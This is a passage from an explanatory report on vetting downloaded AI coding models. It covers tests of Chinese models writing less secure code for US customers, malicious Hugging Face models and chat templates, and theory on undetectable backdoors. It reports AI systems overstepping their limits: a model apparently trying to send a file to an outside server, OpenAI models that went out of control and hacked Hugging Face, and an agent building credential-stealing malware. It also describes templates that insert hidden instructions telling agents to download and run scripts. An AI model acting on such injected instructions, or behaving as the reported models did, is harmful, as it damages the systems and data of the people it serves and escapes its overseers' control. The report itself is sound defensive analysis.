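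When the prompt named the agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. The scores of MiniMax and DeepSeek also rose (20% for one and 5% for the other), Kimi's stayed flat and Claude's fell by 18%. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, below Claude's. Booz Allen found no backdoors in the code and says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose.

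The 130% figure is less certain than it sounds. The technical appendix to *What’s in America’s Code?* reports 3,389 runs in the full experiment, but because of refusals the testers could score only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. That is about 200 per model, spread over several tasks and many versions of the prompt. Help Net Security's summary suggests that the figure comes from a single task, building an administrators' console. If so, it may rest on no more than 15 programs for each version of the prompt, because the testers repeated key tests up to 15 times. Booz Allen gives no confidence intervals.

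A model prompted with "federal agency" may write a larger, more complicated program, which leaves more room for mistakes. The headline figure therefore can't show whether Qwen3-Coder responds to the United States or to government agencies in general. Booz Allen also ran prompts that named a Chinese central government agency, which would be the natural comparison, but the headline figure doesn't use them.

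The evidence on refusals is clearer. Booz Allen asked the models to write software that US agencies might want and Beijing would oppose, such as a reporting platform for Chinese whistleblowers. MiniMax refused 80% of these tasks, Qwen3-Coder 54%, Kimi 32%, DeepSeek 8% and Claude 2%. The testers also wrote matching tasks about Russia to check whether the models were refusing because the work was for US agencies. According to the appendix, the Chinese models refused the China version "in all cases" and accepted the Russia version, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's 8%. Even so, the gap between the Chinese models and Claude suggests that Chinese political rules affect what these models will do. Refusals are a small problem for the software company, and much less serious than code with hidden weaknesses would be, because they are easy to see and the company's database has nothing to do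 with Taiwan.

### The October study of Qwen3-Coder

In October 2026, news outlets reported that Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write hackable software for an American customer than for a Chinese one. The figure comes from Luria's study for Hirundo, a company that alters models' weights to remove unwanted behaviour.

Hirundo ran a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder itself and had it repeatedly build the same web service, in which users sign up, log in and store a private secret. Only the customer's name in the system prompt changed. Hirundo then attacked each running application with exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, and counted it as vulnerable if at least one attack worked. *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, puts the share of vulnerable applications at 70% for a US defence contractor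 and 59% for a Chinese one.

| | Booz Allen | Luria |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four Chinese, one American | Qwen3-Coder, original and altered |
| Tasks | Eight | One |
| Main comparison | US federal agency against no named customer | US defence contractor against Chinese defence contractor |
| Measure | A vulnerability score from several methods | Share of running applications that an attack broke into |
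| Sample | 1,016 scored runs across all models and conditions | 190 applications for each of these customers |
| Result for Qwen3-Coder | Score 130% higher | 70% against 59% |

The 130% and 19% results are compatible. A score can more than double when each program has more flaws, but a share of hackable applications that starts at 59% can rise by at most 69%, because it can't exceed 100%.

Luria's design is better for deciding whether nationality matters, because both customers are defence contractors and a working attack is hard to dispute. But the effect is uncertain, since with 190 applications on each side, a standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 21 percentage points. The study also covers only one task and one Chinese model, with no American model for comparison.

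Hirundo also found that applications for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely than the comparison group's to let any user read everyone else's secrets. When the prompts asked for secure code, applications for the US contractor were still 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's, though this test used a smaller set of 70 applications per prompt.

Luria concludes that the weakness lies in the weights, which is reasonable because Hirundo ran the model itself and no Alibaba server could have interfered. Hirundo then removed what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the gaps disappeared. This fits the theory that political training caused them, but retraining can change many things in a model at once, and Hirundo sells the retraining. Nobody has shown that Alibaba intended the difference, and the model could have picked it up from its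 training text.

The 59% matters more to the software company than the gap, because more than half of the applications were hackable even when the customer was Chinese. If the coding model is derived from Qwen3-Coder, the company needs to check its code for security whether or not the customer's nationality affects it. The company could also keep customers' names out of the prompts, although an agent may still find them in the project's files.

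### The case for blocking by origin

Booz Allen recommends that the US government and operators of critical infrastructure block Chinese models by default. An importer can defend such a rule without claiming that every Chinese model is bad, because tests cannot rule out hidden behaviour and an importer with a capable enemy may not want to depend on them. A normal test can also miss behaviour that nobody is hiding, if it is rare enough. In October 2026 Cohere, a Canadian developer that competes with Alibaba, reported that the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a test file to an Alibaba server in Beijing while working on an unrelated task. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, this happened in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, so an importer who watched 10,000 actions would have had less than a one in ten chance of seeing it.

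Governments can also compel suppliers, and a supplier's good intentions offer little protection if it has no legal way to refuse. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) relied partly on the risk of such compulsion when it ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that DHS signed the order on 24 July 2026 and made it public on 19 October. DHS pointed out that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*, the law gives cyber and intelligence agencies wide powers to access private infrastructure.

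Another argument for a ban is the cost of removing a component later. Booz Allen compares Chinese models to the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which US telephone companies bought because it was cheap. Removing that equipment has cost billions of dollars and was still going on in 2026. Removing a model might be harder, because the code it wrote stays in other products, often without any record of which model wrote it. This is a good reason to record which model wrote what, but it supports a ban only if the code is worse than what another model would have written.

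An importer may also be required to exclude a component. The DHS order covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's technology, so a firm that sells software to a civilian agency has to keep DeepSeek out of it, however well the model does in tests. Agencies can ask for exceptions, but ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) notes that they must explain why the exception is warranted and what else they will do to reduce the risk.

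### The case against

The main objection is that origin predicts behaviour poorly. In Booz Allen's own tests, the best and worst results both came from Chinese models. A rule based on country would have excluded Kimi K2.5, which had the lowest vulnerability score. In Veracode's July 2026 ranking, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max came last, but two other Chinese models, Kimi-K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5, beat several Western ones. CrowdStrike, which found the problem in DeepSeek, wrote that such biases "could affect any LLM".

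Supporters of a ban could answer that average code quality is irrelevant because they fear a deliberate attack, which would not show up in benchmark results. That is fair, but it also means the benchmark results aren't evidence for the ban, which has to be justified by the arguments about compulsion and hidden behaviour.

The argument about compulsion is strong for hosted services and much weaker for downloaded weights. Most of DHS's reasons concern data that users send to DeepSeek's servers or enter when they open an account. An importer that runs the weights on its own machines sends no prompts to China. DHS added that the models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the research DHS cited was about DeepSeek's iPhone app. A government could still force a supplier to plant a backdoor before release,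 but it could not change a copy that the importer had already downloaded.

Outsiders can also examine open weights. Hirundo could run thousands of controlled trials on Qwen3-Coder because Alibaba had published it. The Cohere case shows that outside scrutiny can improve on a first impression. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that other researchers suggested an innocent explanation: Alibaba may have trained the model in practice environments that routinely saved files to Alibaba's cloud. They also objected that Cohere had steered the model in a follow-up test by typing the start of a network command and letting the model finish it. Cohere replied that the original upload attempt happened without such help, and IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* says Cohere published the raw records and a script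 for reproducing the behaviour. Cohere doesn't know whether the behaviour was deliberate. The upload failed because Cohere's test machine had no internet connection, a precaution that would stop such an upload by a model from any country.

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They said these models let people find and fix vulnerabilities and give defenders tools to match the attackers', but acknowledged "real and distinct risks". Some of the signatories release open-weight models themselves, so they have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic did not sign. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and wrote that the opposite was at least as likely. The signatories were defending open release in general,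 not the models of any particular country, so someone could agree with the whole letter and still refuse to run Qwen in a weapons laboratory.

An incident that month showed what defenders can lose when they exclude a country's models. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, recounts OpenAI's announcement that two of its own models had gone out of control and hacked into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, the models' safety rules blocked the work because it looked like hacking. The company used a Chinese model instead, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. A strict ban on Chinese models would have taken away the tool that worked, and it would not have prevented the attack, which came from an American maker's models.

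A rule based on a component's maker is also hard to enforce. Luria reports that 70% of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese base model, and that the American firms Cursor and Harvey built models on Kimi. Since most models on Hugging Face don't document a parent model, an importer often can't tell which country's work it is running. Even if the account that released the software company's fine-tuned model belongs to someone in Ohio, the model could be almost entirely Alibaba's work.

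On balance, blocking by origin makes sense for hosted services that would send sensitive data to a hostile state, and for importers such as defence agencies that a foreign government has a strong reason to attack. For most companies running downloaded weights, the maker's country is a reason to test more carefully but a weak reason to refuse the model. Booz Allen similarly advises private companies to keep untrusted foreign models away from sensitive coding unless the model has been independently tested and is under contract and continuous monitoring. For high-risk work, it recommends American or allied models by default.

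### The Anthropic designation

The Pentagon has also excluded an American maker by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

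The courts have split over two parallel designations under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

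A supplier that can change or restrict a model after delivery could do so when the importer depends on it, whatever the supplier's nationality and even if the model has no flaw. The risk is real, but it applies to almost any hosted model, so it can't by itself explain why the Pentagon should single out one supplier. By this argument, DeepSeek's weights are safer than a hosted model, because DeepSeek has no further power over them once an agency has downloaded them and cut the machine off from the internet. The US government has not always treated the risk as decisive. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, citing Axios, reported that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model despite the designation.

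It is often more useful, and easier, for an ordinary importer to find out what control a supplier still has over a component than which country the supplier is in. The software company's coding model is a set of downloaded weights, so the supplier can't alter the company's copy. But the database skill may fetch instructions or code from the supplier's website each time it runs. If it does, whoever controls that website can change what the agent does to the customer records long after the company has finished testing. The company should keep its own copy of everything the skill needs and block it from fetching anything else.

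## Inspecting the files and loading them safely

The software company has learned what it can about who released its coding model and now has the files on its disk, but it doesn't yet know whether they are safe to open. Loading a model can run a program that the supplier wrote, even if the model looks like just a table of numbers.

### How loading a model can run code

To load a model, software reads its files and rebuilds the model in memory. In some formats, the file itself contains the commands for rebuilding it. The best known is pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pickle file as a series of small commands that Python carries out in order. Some create a number or a list, while others import a function by name from the software on the machine or call it with arguments stored in the file. These commands normally reassemble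 the model, but a malicious file can use them to import and call a function that passes the attacker's command to the operating system. That command runs during loading, with all the privileges of the user who opened the file.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a case from March 2026 in which a supposed language model contained no weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The repository had 108 downloads in three days, and Hugging Face's scanners had either reported no issue or not finished. Checking the file size would have been enough to expose the fake, because even a small language model takes up hundreds of megabytes.

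Many repositories also include ordinary Python scripts for loading the model. The imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that HiddenLayer found relied on one.

A configuration file can refer to code that the user may not notice. The file normally lists settings such as the number of layers, but it can also name a Python file in the repository that defines the model's structure. Suppliers legitimately do this when they publish a design that the standard software doesn't support yet. Hugging Face's libraries are meant to run such a file only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option.

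The chat template, which prepares the text the model reads, is a small program too. If the loading software runs it without restrictions, the template may be able to execute commands on the machine. For models in the GGUF format, JFrog, a software security firm, knows of only one public case, which affected versions of the library llama-cpp-python before 0.2.72. But a template can also do harm without executing commands, by adding hidden instructions to the conversation. If the model is working as an agent, it may act on them.

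### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

The safetensors format stores a model's weights as plain arrays of numbers, with a description of each. The file contains no commands, so the pickle attack is impossible. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, adds that the safetensors loader rejects a file unless the declared arrays fill it exactly, so nobody can attach a program at the end. GGUF also stores data rather than commands, but the software that reads it ignores whatever follows the last array.

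Safetensors protects only the weights file and, like any file format, can't remove a backdoor from the weights. The same repository can still contain a configuration file that points to code, or a malicious chat template. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) argues that sharing only weights moves the trust problem elsewhere, because the supplier then has to distribute the model's structure and any special processing code separately. The software that reads a safe format can also have flaws. In early 2025, researchers disclosed a way for a model in the supposedly safe format of Keras, a machine-learning library, to run code even in the library's safe mode. Weeks later, some scanners on Hugging Face still didn't flag it.

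### The procedure

The company can go through the following steps before it uses the model for anything:

1. **Restrict the formats.** Accept weights only as safetensors or GGUF. This stops every pickle attack, including those that no scanner would recognise.
2. **Scan all the files.** Include the scripts, the configuration and the chat template as well as the weights. This catches malware that resembles something already known.
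3. **Pin the exact revision.** A hub gives every change to a repository its own identifier. Download by the identifier of the scanned revision and record the digests. This catches files that someone swaps after the scan.
4. **Refuse remote code.** Leave trust_remote_code off. This stops code that the configuration file points to, as long as the library enforces the setting correctly.
5. **Load the model in a sandbox first.** A sandbox is an isolated environment, here one with no passwords, access keys or network connection. It limits the damage from anything the earlier steps missed.
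6. **Record what the process attempts.** Log the files it opens, the programs it starts and the connections it tries to make. This can reveal an attack that nobody has seen before.

The database skill needs different treatment at the fourth step because its purpose is to run the supplier's scripts, so someone at the company has to read them.

Refusing pickle files is less restrictive than it used to be. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%). Some came from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so a strict rule would occasionally exclude a respectable model. The company could convert such a model to safetensors, but should do so in the sandbox because conversion normally involves loading the pickle file.

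Another option is a restricted loader, which reads pickle files but allows only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has one. But harmless models sometimes need functions that aren't on the list. PickleBall, a research tool of this type, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models.

### What scanners detect

A pickle scanner reads the commands in a file without running them. Most scanners judge a file by the names of the functions it imports, but harmless and malicious models can use the same function, so these scanners raise many false alarms. Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, that also examines what the file does with each function. They tested three existing scanners, then tested DITTO on a different set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models.

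| Scanner | Models it could scan | Harmless models it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% |

Fickling flags almost everything, so its alerts are nearly useless for deciding what to admit. Hugging Face uses a different scanner, PickleScan. Of the 8,859 popular pickle files with a scan result, Hugging Face had marked 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues classed all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless.

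DITTO also detected all 92 malicious models, but its developers assembled the test set and included a type of attack they had discovered themselves. A scanner that misses 3% of attacks would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 92. Attackers and researchers have repeatedly got malicious files past widely used scanners, so a clean scan should never be the only reason to load a model on an important machine.

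The importer also needs to know which files a scan covered. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face's malware scan covers only files under 2 GB. The weights of a useful coding model are usually larger, so the company should run its own scan.

### The November 2026 scan

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five with malicious GGUF files. These repositories had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day. All five came from two accounts and advertised "uncensored" models or similar variants.

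The account Mir2k had published two model files that each contained a trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of a Windows machine. The trojan was placed after the last array, in a part of the file that loading software does not read, so loading the model did not start it. The chat template instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of code. If the user ran that line in a Windows command window, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. The trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and use the webcam.

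The other three models, from the account timdedid, targeted agents. Whenever the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so nobody knows what the script would have done. This attack is the more worrying one for the software company because its model will have access to the customer database, and a hidden instruction could also tell the model to delete records.

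Of the 3.27 million repositories, only 226,310 contain GGUF files (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*), and the five malicious repositories are about one in 45,000 of these. This rate includes only what one scan could recognise. Düzgün was looking for suspicious templates and hidden bytes in GGUF files, and would not have counted a model with a backdoor in its weights. The scan also missed anything that Hugging Face had already removed.

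The count also depends on what the scanner's author considers malicious. *Canary*, an undated project that checks GGUF templates for hidden manipulation, reports 24 malicious templates among about 185,000 models. It may have used a broader definition or examined models that have since disappeared, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that five is closer to a minimum than a full count.

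The download figure, by contrast, may overstate the number of victims. Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün notes in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Many of those who downloaded a model will never have run the command. Faisal reported that total downloads had reached 2,807 by 28 November. By the 29th, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. KIberblick found that a copy of one timdedid file was still available that day on Ollama, another site for sharing models, where it had 173 downloads. Its digest matched that of the malicious file. An importer can find renamed copies on its own machines by searching for the same digest.

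The Mir2k attack also shows why the company should pin the revision it scanned. The account uploaded its models with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on the 26th. An importer that read and approved a template on the 25th, but let its servers fetch the latest version two days later, would have received the malicious template. Pinning the revision would have kept the harmless one, although the file would still have contained the trojan. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files.

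Malicious templates are easy to spot for anyone who reads them, but Pillar Security, a firm that has studied these attacks, says people don't treat templates as code that matters for security. The company importing the model could compare the model's template with the one the original developer published, or have the loading software ignore the embedded template and use a copy the company has reviewed.

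### A malicious model built by an AI agent

Two days before Düzgün's scan, a Hugging Face account published what looked like a version of Meta's Llama model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's investigation. The configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code, so loading the model with `trust_remote_code` turned on ran that code before any weights were read. The code collected passwords and access keys from the machine and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository.

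JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the malware. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account released a second malicious model, which had no weights and for which Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign of a real victim, and nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

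This attempt was clumsy, but the agent produced a second version within hours, and someone could repeat the attack under a new name with little effort. Refusing remote code would have prevented the code that the configuration pointed to from running. The first model also contained the same code in two pickle files, which PyTorch 2.6 and later block by default.

This malware sent the stolen passwords to Hugging Face, so limiting a company's model servers to connections with Hugging Face would not have blocked it. A server that needs to download models should be able to read from Hugging Face but not write to it, and the sandbox for the first load needs no network connection.

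### The Diffusers flaws

Leaving trust_remote_code off helps only if the library enforces the setting. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, for a time didn't always enforce it. In July 2026 the security firm Zafran published details of several flaws that let a model's own code run with the option off. The Hacker News cites more than 8.1 million downloads of the library that month.

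Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* explains the common cause. Diffusers fetched a model in two separate requests. After the first, it checked the configuration file for custom code. After the second, which fetched the rest of the files, it loaded any code they called for without checking again. If the repository's owner changed the configuration between the two requests, Diffusers checked a harmless version and ran a malicious one. Zafran measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only the first time a machine downloaded the model. Any single attempt is therefore unlikely to succeed, but a popular repository has enough downloads that some will be between the two requests when the configuration changes.

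Other variants didn't depend on timing. In one, the check missed a file with an unexpected name, which the loader then ran. Another variant affected models loaded from a local folder.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, by moving the check to the step that loads the code, which leaves no gap to exploit between checking the code and running it. On an older version, pinning the revision should have defeated the timing attack, because both requests would have returned the same files. It would not have stopped the attack that used an oddly named file, because that file could have been in the pinned revision already.

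Zafran also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models, which the software company may well use for its coding model. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw. The software company should therefore keep its libraries up to date. It should also check the downloaded folder for unexpected Python files before loading anything from it, as the Diffusers maintainers advised users who couldn't update.

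### The first load in a sandbox

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that the dataset's loading script and configuration ran code on a machine Hugging Face used to process datasets. The intruder then gained wider access to that machine, collected credentials for cloud services and internal systems, and used them to move into several other clusters of machines over a weekend. If the code had run in a sealed environment with no credentials, the intruder would have had much more trouble getting any further. Importers should treat datasets with the same suspicion as models.

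The sandbox is also a good place to watch what the model does to the machine. Digregorio and colleagues built a tool for this called RE-MOAT, based on their observation that benign models make only a narrow, predictable set of requests to the operating system. The tool lists the actions expected in each phase of a model's use, such as loading or generating output, and reports any others. It doesn't need to recognise the file format or the attack, so it can report a model that tries to start another program while loading, however its author hid the code.

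The tool was tested on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 models from an earlier study. It raised no false alarms and missed none of the attacks, a much better result than older scanners achieved. The large number of real models makes the low rate of false alarms convincing. The detection rate is less certain, because the demonstration attacks covered only a few known flaws, and an attacker who knows about the tool may behave differently.

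The company should also have the model answer some questions in the sandbox, because the GGUF models from November did nothing suspicious during loading. With the malicious template in place, Mir2k's models began every answer with the attacker's command, so one question would have exposed them. Only a question containing "What is" triggered the timdedid models, but a short list of ordinary questions would probably include one. If the sandbox gave the agent a command tool, the log might show the agent trying to download the script.

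RE-MOAT excludes attacks on a model's answers from its scope. A coding model with a backdoor can make the same requests to the operating system as one without a backdoor and differ only in the code it writes.

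## Testing for hidden harmful behaviour

The software company has loaded its coding model in a sandbox and seen nothing suspicious. The model could still write code with a deliberate security hole when some condition is met. To find out, the company has to check the code the model writes, and the obvious way to start is to give it a few hundred tasks.

### What a clean test run shows

Suppose the company runs 300 tasks and finds no security hole. A model that fails on a share p of such tasks has a (1 − p)^n chance of showing no failures in n independent trials. With p at 1% and n at 300, that chance is about 4.9%, so a model that fails on more than 1% of tasks would pass the run less than one time in twenty. In general, zero failures in n trials puts the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

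A bound of 1% is weak for a model with access to a database, because a model that makes 200 changes a day could still make two bad ones a day. The company would need more than 300,000 clean trials to rule out behaviour as rare as the upload attempts that Cohere reported.

The rule also holds only if the checker catches every failure. If the company's reviewers miss half of all security holes, the bound doubles to 6/n. Running one task 300 times gives a bound only for that task.

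The biggest limitation is that the bound covers only inputs like the ones the company sampled. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that random spot checks miss wrong behaviour on rare inputs. If the company draws its 300 tasks from old support tickets and none of them contains the trigger, a backdoored model can pass with a perfect score. An attacker can then make the model fail every time by putting the trigger into new tickets.

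Some models also behave differently when a task looks like a test. Kimi 2.6 behaved worse in such cases, but another model might behave better in a test than in real use. The company can make its tests harder to recognise by using copies of real tickets and a realistic database, but it can't be sure this works.

### Searching for the trigger

There are far too many possible triggers for the company to try one by one. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10^14, possible sequences of three. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take about 4,000 years, and a fourth token would multiply that by 50,000. Even then, the company would have tried each sequence with only one request, and the backdoor might also need a particular kind of task.

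A trigger can be the topic of the prompt or a mention of events after the model's training ended, rather than a fixed string. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) list examples of both from earlier research in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*.

The search is often easier than this calculation suggests, because backdoors tend to respond to more than the exact trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work too, and that in some models a single token from it was enough. At 1,000 tests a second, the company could try every token on its own in under a minute, though it would still have to recognise the harmful output.

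The company can also look for traces of a backdoor in the model's outputs or weights without guessing the trigger. Mathematically, however, a backdoor need not leave such traces.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier that sorts loan applications into approvals and rejections. The firm delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With this key, the firm can find a tiny change to any application, such as a slightly different loan amount, that flips the decision, and it can then sell approvals.

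A backdoor in a classifier is called undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possibility.

Their first result covers black-box access, where the bank can send inputs and see outputs but not look inside the model. They proved that a dishonest trainer can backdoor any classifier so that nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the original and tampered versions differ. The two versions are therefore equally accurate, and no practical amount of testing will tell them apart. Seeing some of the doctored applications doesn't help an outsider make new ones. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which the company already assumed when it checked its download.

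The second result is stronger but much narrower. It covers white-box access, where the bank has the complete model and its training data. The proof works only for networks with a single hidden layer and for random Fourier features, a simple method that trains a model on randomly chosen features of the input. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, such as finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions).

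In this white-box setting, the dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and controls only the random numbers it uses. A build attestation could therefore list the algorithm and data accurately for a model that contains a backdoor. To rule out the backdoor, somebody would also have to verify where the random numbers came from.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor. A little extra training does not reliably remove one, because they showed that their black-box backdoors can survive it.

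### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that a typical backdoor is undetectable or that anyone can build an undetectable one into a model like the company's. The black-box result matters most for hosted models, because an importer who has the weights can inspect them, and the white-box result doesn't cover large language models.

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) tried to close this gap in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, which extends the white-box result to deep networks and proposes a version for language models. They assume that all suppliers, including honest ones, put their models through a cryptographic process that makes their workings unreadable. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Suppliers on public hubs don't normally scramble their weights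 this way, so a scrambled model would stand out.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor that lets the trainer find pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. If the model's first layer compresses n input numbers into m, even an observer with unlimited computing time has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, in telling the tampered model from an honest one. However, the first layer must be random and stay fixed throughout training, whereas ordinary language models learn theirs.

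Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them in one of the 2022 white-box constructions. Somebody without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the key holder's do, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power, even though it is undetectable.

Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning training data, so that the model learns the trigger rule from the labels of its training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves that if the rule reaches the model only through those labels, the backdoor can't have the protection that cryptography gives to a secret key. A defender with the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko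 found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

This result will mostly help after an attack, because the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and an importer who has never seen the trigger has none. Kaneko also notes that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different problem from detecting a backdoor.

An importer who can't find a backdoor in advance may still be able to detect it while the component is running. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and changes a function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function and an ordinary input, or the changed function and the trigger, and must decide which pair it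 has received.

One strategy is to predict the function's answer on an input from its answers on other inputs, compare the prediction with the actual answer, and take a majority vote over several repetitions. With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of being wrong is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a class of functions can be. Rare triggers are therefore easier to catch, at least in theory. With realistic computing time, the defence still works for functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples, but under cryptographic assumptions it can't work for every program of reasonable size. Assuming a random trigger also favours the defender, because Christiano and colleagues note that an attacker who could choose the trigger would find it too easy to avoid detection.

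There is some practical evidence that backdoors can be detected while a model is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which simple classifiers used the internal activity of deliberately backdoored models to distinguish, almost perfectly, moments when a model was about to misbehave from normal ones, without information about the trigger. The same signal may be missing in another family of models, or if the attacker prepared for this kind of monitoring.

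In some cases, users can also remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give the example of a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results. The program never receives x and y together, so it can't reliably fail on that pair. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes errors very rare. The paper proves similar results for tasks in which the right answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or one of certain simple logical rules, but writing database code is nothing like these tasks.

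### Tests that need only the model's output

A user who can only send text to a model and read its replies can still find some backdoors. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) sent a model an ordinary message, such as a question about making coffee, then sent each reply back as the next message, for up to ten steps. The idea is that the text drifts towards whatever the model saw in fine-tuning, which may include the trigger.

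The test covered six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, using 20 different starting messages for each. Of the 120 chains, 23 (19.2%) set off a backdoor, in five of the six models. Repeating the same message ten times set off a backdoor for only one of the 120 combinations of model and message. The clean versions of the models produced two false alarms, both from the same Llama model, which had mentioned surveillance in harmless contexts. Precision was therefore 92.0% (23 of 25 alarms).

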